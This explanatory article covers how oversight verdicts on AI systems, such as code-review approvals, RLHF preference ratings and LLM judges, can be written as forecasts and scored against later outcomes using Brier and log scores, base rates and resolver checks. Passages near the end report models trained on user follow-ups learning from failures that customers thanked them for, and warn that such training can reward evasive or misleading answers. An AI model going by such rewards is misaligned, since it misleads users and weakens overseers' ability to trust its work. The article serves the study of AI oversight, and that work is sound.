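# Checking oversight judgments of AI against later outcomes

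## What it means to check an oversight judgment against what happened later

An oversight judgment is a verdict by a person or an AI evaluator that something an AI system has done or is about to do is safe or helpful. For example, a programmer approves code that a model wrote, an annotator prefers one chatbot answer to another, or a company decides that a new model is ready for the public. Whoever gives the verdict usually can't verify it at the time, but later events may show whether it was right. Checking the judgment means comparing the verdict with those events.

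In code review, for example, software teams check each proposed change before they merge it into the shared code. The reviewer can now be an AI system. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's Copilot reviewer can submit an approval that counts toward the number a project requires. The option is off by default, and any new edit to the proposed change cancels the approval, so each approval applies to one exact version of the code. Suppose Copilot approves a change to a payment system on the first of September. By the first of December, the change has caused an outage, a programmer has undone it, or it has run without trouble. The horizon is the three months between the judgment and when its outcome is checked.

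Many records of this kind already exist. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed more than 26,000 merged changes in public software projects for 90 days each. Programmers reverted (undid) 11.5 percent of the changes written by people. For five AI coding agents, the rate ranged from 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5 percent for Devin. Kraishan compared the writers of the code, not its reviewers, but someone accepted each change, so the same records could in principle be used to grade the approvals.

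They would need careful reading. Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages that programmers attach to their edits, which misses any rewrite the messages don't mention. People also don't assign tasks to agents at random, so Devin may have had harder work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counted verified fixes within 30 days instead of reverts within 90, and found them after 4.5 percent of merged agent changes, 1.62 times the rate for human changes. Kraishan's revert rate for all five agents combined is about 8 percent, well below the rate for human code. AI-written code therefore looks worse than human code when fixes are counted but better when reverts are, and a reviewer's record would also depend on which outcome was counted.

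### What each judgment implies about the future

To say "this action is safe" is to predict that some harm will not happen. For example, an overseer might predict that an approved change will not take the payment system down, or that an agent with permission to tidy a database will not delete the customer list. Such a prediction is wrong if the harm happens within the period the overseer had in mind, but it can't be confirmed until that period ends. A safety judgment that doesn't specify a period is therefore hard to score.

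Checking the judgment "this answer is helpful" means finding out whether the answer served the user's purpose, for example whether the laptop runs the program the user bought it for, the tax return is accepted, or the advice on a lease holds up when the landlord objects. The user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation doesn't measure this. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a laptop will run the program, the user leaves just as pleased as someone who was told the truth, and discovers the error only when the laptop arrives.

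A judgment that a model is fit for release covers a great many actions and answers. Some harm will almost certainly follow the release of any widely used model, so one bad incident does not by itself refute the judgment. A rate of harm above what the evaluators were prepared to accept would count against it, as would an event of a kind they had ruled out. Later outcomes can test the evaluators' forecast of harm, but not their decision about how much harm the benefits justify.

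### Why the ratings come first and the consequences later

Judgments of helpfulness decide what gets through and also shape the models themselves, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, rate them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that highly rated answers become more likely.

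The preferences are usually choices between pairs. An annotator reads a question and two candidate answers, A and B, and picks the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual statistical treatment, the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a score r and takes the chance that the annotator picks A to be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

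Annotators are equally likely to choose either answer when the scores are equal, and have about a 73 percent chance of choosing A when its score is one point higher. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include what either answer led to. If annotators tend to choose the confident answer over the correct one, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores.

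RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem or code that has to pass a set of tests. Annotators then don't have to guess whether the result is correct. But the program still grades the result immediately, and a code change that passes every test can still fail months later.

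Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly ask a large language model (LLM) to do the rating, an arrangement they call "LLM-as-a-judge". *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists biases in these judges toward answers of a certain length, answers in a certain position, and output like their own. The same survey notes that researchers typically test a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones, and *Metric Match* (2026) describes that comparison as a common way of deciding whether the judge can stand in for people. The comparison is useful, but if the human raters and the AI judge overlook the same flaw, the test counts their agreement in the judge's favor.

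All of these ratings are immediate feedback, meaning that the rater gives them before the rated behavior has had consequences. Hindsight feedback comes from a rater who has seen consequences. These can be real or generated by a model, as in the hindsight simulation that *RLHS* (2025) proposes.

Two figures from the AI company Anthropic, both about AI code review, show how immediate feedback on a judge differs from a check against later outcomes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reported that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1 percent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is immediate feedback, and it covers only the problems the reviewer raised, so it leaves out any bugs the reviewer missed. *When AI builds itself*, published three months later, reported a check against outcomes. Staff traced past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service to the bugs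 behind them and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users. This figure is much more informative about misses, but it comes with no count of false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs.

Anthropic's second report also includes a test judged in hindsight. Its researchers picked 129 moments at which a human researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate model, which was shown how the session ended, then chose between the human's step and the AI's. The best model of April 2026 won 64 percent of these comparisons. Even so, the judge had only the outcome of the human's step to go on, because nobody had tried the step the AI suggested.

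### When experience makes a good judge

Psychologists have studied when practice improves judgment, which bears on whether overseers can improve when outcomes arrive late. The best-known answer is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career on the errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes among firefighters and nurses. They had expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled intuition needs two things. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the judge can observe and what happens next. The judge must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise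 in making decisions exists, but only under specifiable conditions.

Weather forecasting meets both conditions fairly well. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained, and by then has made another forecast. Kahneman and Klein point out, though, that forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Long-range political forecasting is at the other extreme. They cite a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events over the long term. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so there are no valid cues for an expert to learn.

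Tetlock could establish this only by comparing forecasts with what happened. Such comparisons can reveal a lack of skill even where judges could never have learned the skill from outcomes, and they are necessary because judges are poor at noticing the lack themselves. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

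Oversight of AI probably falls on both sides of this line, sometimes within one job. A code reviewer hears quickly about a change that crashes the program, but may hear nothing about a design that makes every later change a little harder. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. As for the cues, *Who Finishes the Job?* looked at signals outside the code and found only minor differences, at the time of merging, between agent changes that later needed a fix and those that did not. Reading the code helps somewhat. The paper cites a model by Rahman and Shihab that reads the code and predicts later modification with an AUC of 0.671. Given one change that was later modified and one that was not, the model ranks the pair correctly about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. The environment therefore offers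 some useful cues, but it is far less predictable than chess.

Feedback can be misleading as well as slow. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with misleading feedback "wicked". The standard example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before symptoms showed. The physician felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and the predictions always came true because the physician's unwashed hands spread the disease from patient to patient. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the idea by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply what they learned. In a kind environment, the information in the two settings matches apart from random error, while in a wicked one it differs systematically. For example, a personnel manager who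 sees only how hired applicants perform learns nothing about the rejected ones, and if the hired applicants also get the best mentors, their good results partly reflect the mentoring.

An overseer who blocks an action is in the manager's position, because the action never runs and its outcome is missing. Deliberate deception adds to the problem. Brooker (2019) applies Hogarth's terms to computer systems in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* and observes that in security an attacker is actively trying to make the environment wicked. The distinction between random and systematic error is useful for scoring overseers. Random error shrinks as cases accumulate, but Hogarth and colleagues warn that a larger sample may not reduce a systematic mismatch. Seeing more patients, for example, would only have improved the physician's reputation.

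### Scoring the judge and training the model

People can use a known outcome to score the judge or to train the model it judged. To score the judge, the company that let Copilot approve changes looks up which of them failed, compares Copilot's record with that of its human reviewers, and decides how far to rely on each. This leaves the model that wrote the code unchanged. To train the judged model, developers turn the outcome into a reward, so that the coding model becomes more likely to write changes like those that lasted three months and less likely to write changes like those that didn't.

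A flaw in the outcome data does different damage when the data is used to score judges than when it is used to train a model. Suppose that programmers seldom revert very large changes because it is too much trouble. A company scoring its reviewers will then overrate those who approve large changes, but an analyst who notices can correct for size. A model trained on the same records is rewarded for writing large changes and will tend to write more of them, which makes the records less informative. A reward model is itself a judge, though its ratings are used to train another model. Comparing those ratings with later outcomes is still scoring, and becomes training only when the outcomes change what the other model does.

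Two machine-learning methods have "hindsight" in their names, but neither compares an overseer's verdict with its later consequences. Hindsight experience replay relabels an agent's failed attempt as a success at whatever goal it happened to reach. The method in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) trains a model on sample outputs paired with feedback on them.

### The objection

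Kahneman and Klein write that the feedback professionals receive on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The main objection to checking oversight judgments against outcomes is that this feedback has the same three problems.

Outcomes can arrive too late to score the reviewer currently in use. By the time a change has run for three months, the developers may have replaced both the model that wrote it and the model that approved it.

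The failures that matter most are also very rare, so a careless overseer can have the same clean record as a careful one for years.

Later outcomes are also confounded, because many things besides the quality of the judgment affect them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides a small example from a company that had told its staff to double their output. In the week after merging a change labeled as AI-written, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other work in the same month. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which defective code gives nobody a reason to do. These authors were busier in general, and someone who counted only the bug fixes would have blamed reviewers for letting bad code through.

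## Writing a judgment as a claim that can be scored

Copilot's approval in the payment example amounts to the statement "this change is safe". In December, two engineers could agree on every fact about the past three months and still disagree about whether that statement was true, if one counts a four-minute slowdown as harm and the other doesn't. To score the approval, someone first has to replace it with a claim that both engineers would judge the same way.

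### From "this is safe" to a claim about the future

The judgment "this change is safe" first needs an event, as in "this change will not cause an outage". "Outage" then needs a threshold, such as more than 5 percent of payments failing for at least ten minutes in a row. The claim also needs a population, meaning the cases it covers. The company might include live customer payments in every country and exclude programmers' test payments. With a time horizon added, the claim becomes: "Between 1 September and the end of 30 November, this change will not cause more than 5 percent of live customer payments to fail for at least ten minutes in a row."

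The cause of an outage can still be hard to identify, since programmers may have merged several changes that day. The company therefore names a resolver in advance, an engineer who neither wrote nor approved the change. On 7 December the resolver will read the incident log and count the change as a cause if the log lists it as one. The rule should also cover a log with missing entries. Forecasting platforms annul a question they can't settle, dropping it from the scoring.

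The choice of resolver can change what a claim is about. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which forecasters predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This question has a definite answer, but it is about Bostrom's opinion rather than whether such intelligence exists. The institute later confused the two kinds of question in its own work. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of a panel of AI experts, it reported forecasts of what the panel would later think as if they were ordinary probabilities, then corrected the report.

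A bare approval also doesn't show how confident the reviewer was. Two reviewers may both approve even if one sees a 0.1 percent chance of an outage and the other a 10 percent chance. The company should therefore ask for the probability, always in the same format, because the format can affect the answer. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who gave odds put the risk of human extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), called the size of the effect surprising but expected it to be smaller among experts and practiced forecasters.

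Finally, the company needs a time-stamped record that nobody can edit. Otherwise a reviewer could change a probability or delete an entry after learning the outcome. A log that accepts only additions is enough. For an AI reviewer, the record should also include the model's version and the information it had. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, kept such a record when they tested AI forecasters for the company FutureSearch. They saved the results of web research in October 2025, so that a model released later could forecast from the same material without seeing newer reports.

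The finished entry might read: "There is a 2 percent probability that an outage between 1 September and 30 November will cause more than 5 percent of live customer payments to fail for at least ten minutes, and that the incident log will list this version of the change as a cause of the outage."

### What the rewriting leaves out

Most people would take "safe" to mean more than this claim covers. The claim would still resolve in the reviewer's favor if the change leaked card numbers, overcharged every customer by a cent, or made next year's work on the payment system harder. The same is true if the change caused a nine-minute outage, or an outage on 2 December. An all-day outage also counts the same as a ten-minute one.

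The company can write more claims, one for leaks and one for overcharging, with separate thresholds for severe cases. It can't write one for a harm that nobody has thought of, although people rely on safety reviewers partly to notice such harms. It also has to decide which few claims are worth the effort. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for choosing questions about the risk from AI, a subject too broad to resolve directly. Experts drew up simplified networks of questions, and the researchers looked for those whose answers would measurably change an estimate of the larger risk. If an outage would hardly change anyone's opinion of how well Copilot spots security holes, a record of outages is a poor test of that skill.

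Rewriting a judgment this way also separates the forecast from the decision, and outcomes can test only the forecast. For example, if an outage would cost the company 50 times as much as holding the change back, the company should approve the change only when the probability of an outage is below 2 percent.

### Why the scoring formula matters

A reviewer states a probability q that an event will happen, and the outcome Y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest penalty is the distance between them, |Y − q|, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, calls the absolute loss. This penalty gives reviewers a reason to report a probability they don't believe. A reviewer who believes the chance of an outage is 10 percent expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for reporting 10 percent, but 0.10 for reporting zero. Reporting zero gives the lowest expected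 penalty to any reviewer who believes the chance is below 50 percent.

The Brier score squares the distance:

Brier score = (q − Y)²

If the reviewer believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reviewer can't change the last term, which depends only on p. The first term falls to its minimum of zero when q equals p, so the reviewer does best by reporting their true belief. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters can't expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs.

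The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(q) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

Its expected value is also lowest at q = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Developers can also use them as rewards when training a forecasting model.

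According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score. Published scores can't always be compared directly, because conventions differ. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* adds up the squared errors for every possible answer and puts a minus sign in front. For a yes-or-no question, the result is twice the size of the Brier score defined above, and higher values are better. In this section, lower is better for both scores.

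The Brier score and the log score differ most when someone calls an event nearly impossible and it happens. After an outage, a reviewer who had said 2 percent gets a Brier score of 0.96, and one who had said 0.1 percent gets 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their log scores are 3.9 and 6.9. A reviewer who had said zero gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. A company that cares whether a risk is one in fifty or one in a thousand learns more from the log score, but a single zero makes a reviewer's average infinite if the event happens, so many companies would want to forbid a stated probability of exactly zero.

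### Two reviewers and ten claims

Suppose two reviewers each estimate the probability that each of ten changes will cause an outage, and one change does. Reviewer A says 10 percent every time. Reviewer B says 2 percent for the nine harmless changes and 60 percent for the one that fails. A's average Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.090, and B's is (9 × 0.0004 + 0.16) / 10 = 0.016.

A is nevertheless the better calibrated of the two, since A said 10 percent and 10 percent of the changes failed. B is better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the changes that fail than to those that don't. Bosse and colleagues use a standard formula that separates these qualities. It groups together the claims that received similar probabilities and splits the Brier score into three parts:

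Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of claims and the share of that group that came true. Refinement measures discrimination by how far each group's share differs from the overall rate, which is the share of all claims that came true. Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus that rate, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same claims.

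| | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Refinement | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Reviewer B | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts are of little use to the company because they don't show which change to hold back. B's calibration error comes almost entirely from the single 60 percent forecast. One event either happens or doesn't, so even an ideal forecaster who says 60 percent will miss by at least 40 points. Judging calibration takes many claims at each probability level, and ten changes are also too few to rule out that B was lucky.

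AI forecasters show the same split on a larger scale. On 1,499 questions about news events in late 2025, Bosse and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the full GPT-5, with an error of 0.015 against 0.018. GPT-5 still had the better Brier score, 0.149 against 0.155, because it was better at discrimination, which means telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The AUC that *Who Finishes the Job?* cites for predicting later code changes measures only discrimination, so it would stay the same if the model halved every probability.

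### When almost nothing goes wrong

A's score of 0.090 is ordinary, but raw Brier scores look misleadingly good when failures are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of approved changes cause an outage, and a reviewer gives a probability of 1 percent every time without opening the code. The average score is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. This is much better than B's 0.016, even though only B told the bad change apart from the others.

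A reviewer who reads the code might instead give 20 out of 1,000 changes a 40 percent chance of failing, and the other 980 a 0.2 percent chance. Suppose eight of the 20 fail, and two of the 980. Most companies would be very glad to catch eight of ten outages by holding back only 20 changes. But the reviewer's average Brier score is 0.0068, only 0.0031 better than the score for saying 1 percent every time.

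The remedy is to compare each reviewer with someone who knows only the base rate, the share of all such changes that fail:

Skill score = 1 − (reviewer's Brier score / Brier score from always stating the base rate)

A skill score of 1 means perfect foresight, zero means no improvement on the base rate, and a negative score means the company would have done better to ignore the reviewer. The reviewer who always says 1 percent gets zero, as does Reviewer A. The careful reader of code gets 0.31 and Reviewer B gets 0.82. On the news questions, where 29 percent of the events happened, always saying 29 percent would have scored about 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in that test, scored 0.134, which gives it a skill score of about 0.35.

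A base rate from earlier changes is best, because one computed from the outcomes being scored gives the comparison forecaster information that no reviewer had at the time, which makes every reviewer look a little worse. The company also has to choose which changes the base rate covers. Large changes to a payment system fail more often than corrections to a help page, so a reviewer could earn a positive skill score against the overall rate just by noticing which kind of change it was. Comparing the reviewer with the rate for similar changes removes this advantage.

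### A tournament on existential risk, scored three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy over periods of up to about two years. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

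Nobody can score those estimates yet. The tournament also included questions with much nearer dates, however, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in all. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened on three tests for language models (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

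| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong each time. But someone who underestimated the general pace of progress in language models would probably be wrong on all four results, so these are not separate tests of judgment.

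Other forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark results by more than the other forecasters did. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had again underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that experts had too, but by less. Todd's own forecast, which was higher than most, was that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September. Forecasts over a single year can be more accurate.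 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent.

Although the experts were more accurate on AI, they and the superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy across all 38 questions in the tournament. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50.

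Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The reviewer who always says 1 percent does well for much the same reason. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

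The institute wanted to learn whose estimates of long-run risk deserved more trust. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on risk by 2100, and none was statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence that no link exists, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's accuracy score, which would hide a modest correlation. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Still, the result means that neither side can cite its near-term record to support its estimate of extinction risk. Similarly, a reviewer with a good skill score on 90-day outages has shown that they can foresee 90-day outages, but the company would need other grounds for trusting that reviewer's opinion on whether an AI agent might one day sabotage the payment system.

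### When the resolver is wrong

The recorded outcome can be wrong, as well as the forecast. Epoch AI first reported the 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6 percent. The median forecast had been 60 percent, so the correction doubled its error.

Bosse and colleagues measured how often this happens when AI systems resolve questions. Three AI agents searched the web for the answer to each of their 1,499 questions, and a different model helped settle the 131 on which the agents disagreed. When a human expert carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, the automatic answer was wrong on four. Two had the wrong yes or no, and the other two should have been annulled because the data the question relied on didn't exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 percent. *Consistency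 Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports a similar accuracy of over 95 percent for another automatic resolver. Half of the discrepancies in that study came from contradictory information online, which left even the researchers unsure of the answer.

A resolver error rate of a few percent does limited damage when 29 percent of events happen, as in the news questions, but it does far more when failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes cause an outage and the resolver wrongly blames 2 percent of the harmless ones. The record will contain about 30 outages, of which 20 never happened or had another cause. A reviewer who correctly gave each change a 1 percent chance of causing an outage will seem to have underestimated the risk by a factor of three.

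Resolvers can also miss real failures. Safety claims are prone to this error because they usually predict that something will not happen. Bosse and colleagues point out that a lack of reports is good evidence that an event didn't happen only if the event would have been widely reported, as an American attack on Greenland would be. Their agents wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list because a web search turned up nothing and they did not check the list. In the payment example, customers will complain about an outage within minutes, but a slow leak of card numbers could leave no entry in the incident log, so the resolver of a claim about leaks needs to search for them.

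A company can estimate its resolver's errors by resolving some claims twice. The second resolver should see neither the first answer nor the reviewer's probability. If two resolvers each err independently on 3 percent of yes-or-no claims, they will disagree on about 6 percent. Half the disagreement rate is therefore roughly the error rate, but only if the errors are independent. In the FutureSearch test, two copies of the same model with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a third copy, which had different instructions, on 100 or slightly more. The closer agreement between the first two probably reflects shared mistakes more than accuracy, and when all the agents made the same mistake, the question did not go to the tiebreaker. The second resolver should therefore be a different model or, better, a person. Manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes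 per question, so a sample of 100 takes about 22 hours.

When failures are rare, a random sample of 100 claims might contain one outage or none, so it makes more sense to check every outage on record and a random sample of the changes that seem to have gone well. If two resolvers disagree about a claim, a third person can decide whether someone made a mistake, the data were missing, or the wording allowed both answers. More careful resolvers would make fewer mistakes, but the way to fix ambiguous wording is to write clearer claims next time.

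*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* discarded any question on which its resolver contradicted the original news article. Discarding them is reasonable for test questions but riskier for an overseer's record, because the disputed cases may be the hardest to judge. The company can instead keep them and compute each reviewer's score twice, once with every disputed case counted as a failure and once with none counted as failures. If Copilot beats the human reviewers under one count and loses under the other, the company does not yet know which is better.

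## Choosing an outcome to wait for

The payment company waits three months before it checks Copilot's approval. A shorter wait could miss a slow leak of card numbers, and the reviewer could be gone by the end of a much longer one. The choice is harder for advice. Suppose a chatbot advises a warehouse worker to retrain as an electrician, and an overseer judges the answer helpful. The worker thanks the chatbot within a minute and signs up for a course within days, but may soon cancel. A few weeks later, they can say in a survey whether they are still attending. Their income will show whether the retraining paid off, but only after several years.

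| Outcome | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's next message | Minutes | Errors the user can see at once | Anything the user can't check yet |
| A returned product or reverted change | Days to weeks | Faults bad enough for someone to act on | Faults that nobody notices or bothers to undo |
| A follow-up survey | Weeks to months | What people say they did and how they feel | People who drop out, and inaccurate memories |
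| Health or income | Years | Much of what people wanted the advice for | The advice's own share among many other causes |

Outcomes measured later are usually closer to what the worker cares about, but other events have had more time to affect them. A recession could make good advice look bad, and a shortage of electricians could do the reverse.

### The user's next message

Companies already hold huge numbers of follow-up messages from users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train a model on these messages without labeling them first. The method relies on the model often being able to correct its answer after reading the user's complaint.

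Call the conversation so far x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible token a probability. The researchers record the probability of each token in y. They then add o to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer, and have the same model compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer for this. The advantage of the token in position i is

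A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ],

where π is the model's probability and y_<i stands for the tokens before position i. If the user's message lowers a token's probability from 50 percent to 5 percent, the advantage is ln(0.1) = −2.3, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. A positive advantage makes it more likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model says yes, adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Once the complaint is in the prompt, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them.

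The researchers trained four small open models on about 14,000 real conversations between people and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so imitation can't explain the gains. The method also gave little weight to follow-ups unrelated to the answer.

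None of these tests measured what users later did with an answer. The gains may also depend on the kind of question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to learn from the content of users' feedback as well as from whether it was positive. This helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

A follow-up message counts as an outcome only if the user had seen a consequence of the AI's response when they wrote it, as when a programmer reports that the code crashed. If a warehouse worker says thanks for career advice before seeing how it turns out, the message is immediate feedback from one more rater, who may know less about careers than the overseer did.

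Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when users can't see the result. A small AI agent handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a booking, and trained each night on the attempts that its customers seemed to approve of. The customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had changed anything, and Kongsilp points out that a reaction carries no information that the user did not have. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

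In a second simulation, an online shop, the customer did know whether the agent had bought the right thing. After two weeks, four of five agents that learned from reactions scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by agents that learned from the true result. The fifth fell to zero after its first night, when it learned from a single customer who had politely given up. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although their training examples stayed clean. Kongsilp attributes this decline to a shortage of clear approval. These were very small models with simulated customers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial chatbots, but customers who don't know whether the agent was right would be a problem for a model of any size.

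A model can also influence the follow-up message it receives. Users may thank it for a confident answer whether or not the answer is right, much as customers in simulated shopping can be satisfied with a purchase that serves them badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that users could deliberately steer a model toward unsafe behavior. They also prove that their method maximizes the user's hidden reward under idealized assumptions. But the model learns about this reward only through what the user writes, so the proof gives no protection when the user is mistaken.

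The same limits apply to using follow-ups to score an overseer rather than to train a model. An annotator who approved a confident error would get credit for it each time a user said thanks. Conversations without a follow-up are also hard to score. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the researchers' collection ended after one answer, and the log doesn't show whether those users got what they needed or gave up.

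### A return or a reverted change

Returning a laptop requires the buyer to notice that something is wrong and make some effort. A return is therefore better evidence than a complaint in the chat, and the chatbot has less influence over it. But some buyers return a laptop because they found a cheaper one, and others keep one that doesn't run the program because they missed the return deadline.

For code, an earlier sign is available because a project's maintainers may reject a change before it is merged. But a rejection is another oversight judgment, and it is often weak evidence about quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7 percent of rejected agent changes reflected clear failures by the agent.

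How long a company waits after a merge can change the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) returns to data that tracked the lines added by 2,802 merged changes for at least five months. It compares AI agents with people using a hazard ratio, which is 1 if both groups' lines are equally likely to be modified at any given moment. In the first 14 days the ratio was 1.01, so a company that stopped then would have seen almost no difference. Over the whole period it was 0.83, meaning that programmers modified the agents' lines later than human ones in the same projects.

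The longer wait has its own costs, because it leaves out recent changes and because programmers also modify sound code to add features.

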